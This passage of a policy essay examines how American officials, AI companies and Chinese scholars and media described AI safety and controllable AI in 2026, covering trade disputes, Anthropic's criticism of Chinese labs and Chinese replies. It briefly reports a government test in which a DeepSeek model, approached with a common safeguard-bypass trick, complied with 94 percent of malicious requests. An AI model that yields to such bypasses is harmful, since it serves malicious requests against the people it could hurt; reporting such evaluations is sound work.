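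The framework's readers also disagree about motive. The Reuters report in The Straits Times took the frameworks and Xi's words on human control to mean that Beijing considers runaway AI "serious enough to plan for". Others looked at what the minister of state security wrote the same week. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, opened with the minister's inclusion of a threat to the political regime among six risks. The texts are compatible, since they came from different parts of the government and a leadership can fear both popular rebellion and losing control of AI.

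### How Americans described Chinese safety language in 2026

American officials mostly ignored the terms. In mid-September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, President Trump wrote that the only "guardrails" the country needed were a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). He argued that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more American open-source models to counter Chinese ones. The Associated Press report published by ABC News as *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes both men on China, but neither comments on anything Chinese officials had written about safety.

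The Office of the US Trade Representative was an exception, but its 2026 complaint about "secure and controllable" policies continued the argument of 2015. As far as the public record shows, the office paid the closest attention to the phrase and read it as a trade barrier, about two months before Xi used it in a speech about keeping AI under human control.

The two governments' actions were friendlier than their statements. On 24 September, ten days after Trump publicly rejected guardrails, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their "first AI dialogue", although American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden.

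AI companies took more interest in Chinese safety work, but were skeptical of it. In May Anthropic acknowledged that growing numbers of researchers in China's laboratories and policy community worried about safety, but said this concern had not led to safety practices equal to those of American laboratories. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic also cited an American government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models, when the testers used a common trick to get around the models' safeguards.

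These figures are good evidence that some Chinese models are easy to misuse. They are weaker evidence of whether Chinese officials or engineers fear losing control of AI, which is a different danger. A company may also run tests without publishing the results. Anthropic was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and it competes with the developers it criticized. Those interests are a reason to check the numbers but not enough to dismiss them, and the 94 percent figure came from the government.

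In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step plan for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Agreement with authoritarian governments comes last, "to the extent this is possible", and depends on ways to verify that they comply. Amodei treats China as a government that others must bargain with and inspect, so its own statements about controllable AI carry little weight in the plan. Stan points out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anyone in Beijing who read both requests would have had trouble believing that the request for an agreement was only about safety.

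Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement on AI safety. But Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the two leaders did not need a formal agreement and only had to acknowledge that AI "poses risks to both countries". Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia explained the Chinese position in terms close to the old language of self-reliance. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Su says that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms.

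### Chinese replies

Some Chinese scholars answered the charge of empty words by listing projects. In a 2020 survey, Wu and colleagues wrote that governments, research organizations and companies in China had published principles and started to develop the technology to apply them. They openly acknowledged how much was still missing, but did not address the critics' main complaint, which was about what the state does with systems that work.

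Another reply is that foreign research is out of date. *China’s Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022), an article on the website of a Tsinghua University center, argues that existing studies have not fully accounted for changes in how China sees the ethical risks of AI. It traces policy to a fairly stable group of officials, academics and business people who learn from one another. This is a fair correction to the idea that the Party dictates every line of policy, but the article also finds that government actors cultivate and lead the group, which limits how far the academics can push for change.

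In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, Zhu (2022), of the University of Turku in Finland, systematically reviewed the Chinese academic literature on AI ethics, recording which problems scholars discussed and which solutions they preferred. Their near-term concerns largely matched international guidelines, but their concerns about AI's long-term effects differed significantly. They also tended to prefer binding regulation to weak ethical guidelines, so many agreed with TechNode that another list of principles would not achieve much.

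The replies of 2026 were more political. Four days after calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", the *Global Times* argued that all of humanity shares the risks of AI and that no country can deal with them alone. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) cites as evidence a poll at a Yale business school event, where 93 percent of those asked thought the danger was real. The newspaper accepted the American view of the danger but not the American terms. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI.

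Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gave a more personal answer in a blog post of 13 September that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu expected AI to match his own specialized programming within six months to a year. He felt he had to keep working because other companies would build the same models without him. He imagined a future in which a few technology companies hold most resources and everyone else has only weak AI, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent it.

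Liu fears control by an American company, rather than by a foreign government or the AI itself. His remedy is to make the most advanced AI open and cheap for everyone, whereas the official remedy, which Xi has called for, is chips and software that China controls.
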